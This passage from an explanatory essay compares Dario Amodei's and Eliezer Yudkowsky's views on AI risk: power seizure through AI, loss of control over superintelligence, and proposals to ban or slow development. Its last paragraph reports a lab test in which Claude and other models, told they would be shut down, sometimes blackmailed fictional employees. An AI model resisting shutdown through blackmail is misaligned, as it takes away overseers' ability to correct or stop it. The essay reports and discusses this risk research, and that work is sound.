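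Amodei ranked the two kinds of AI misuse more clearly, saying people should worry "likely substantially more" about someone using AI to seize or keep power than about small groups using it to kill. Dictators now need many people to carry out their orders, and some refuse, but an AI-run army or police force might never refuse. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that turn the technology on their own citizens, and he ranked AI companies lower. The ruthless elite Kaczynski described, in a passage Joy quoted and then mostly ignored, is one of the main dangers in Amodei's account. Amodei also feared that such rulers would use AI surveillance, which was Bostrom's remedy for misuse by small groups, and he warned that overreacting to terrorism could produce "an autocratic surveillance state".

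Yudkowsky still ranked the danger from AI itself above human misuse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. They reasoned that companies can't choose what goals a system ends up with, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. If this is right, the builder's intentions hardly matter. Yudkowsky had made the same point about al-Qaeda in 2004, and the book applied it to every laboratory in the world.

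Amodei rejected this kind of certainty. He agreed that training could go wrong in many strange ways, but he thought the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power relies on hidden assumptions, especially that a model consistently pursues one narrow goal. In his experience, models pick up a range of humanlike characters from what people have written, and training then selects among them. Much of the disagreement about misuse depends on whether he is right, because people can misuse a superintelligence only if it obeys them.

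The two sides also disagree about relinquishment, on which Yudkowsky's view has changed greatly. In 2001 he expected a ban on AI to leave the work to less responsible people. By 2025 he and Soares wanted an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced by governments monitoring advanced computer chips. Amodei considered stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In one respect, the ban would be easier to enforce than Joy's. Training the most powerful AI systems takes huge numbers of specialized chips in enormous buildings, so for now it is more like making plutonium than copying a file. That advantage would shrink if people found ways to build such systems with fewer or cheaper chips.

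Researchers now have some experimental evidence about machines acting against their makers' wishes. Amodei described a laboratory test in which researchers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they were going to shut it down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same. Critics have called such tests artificial. Amodei replied that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognize only afterwards.
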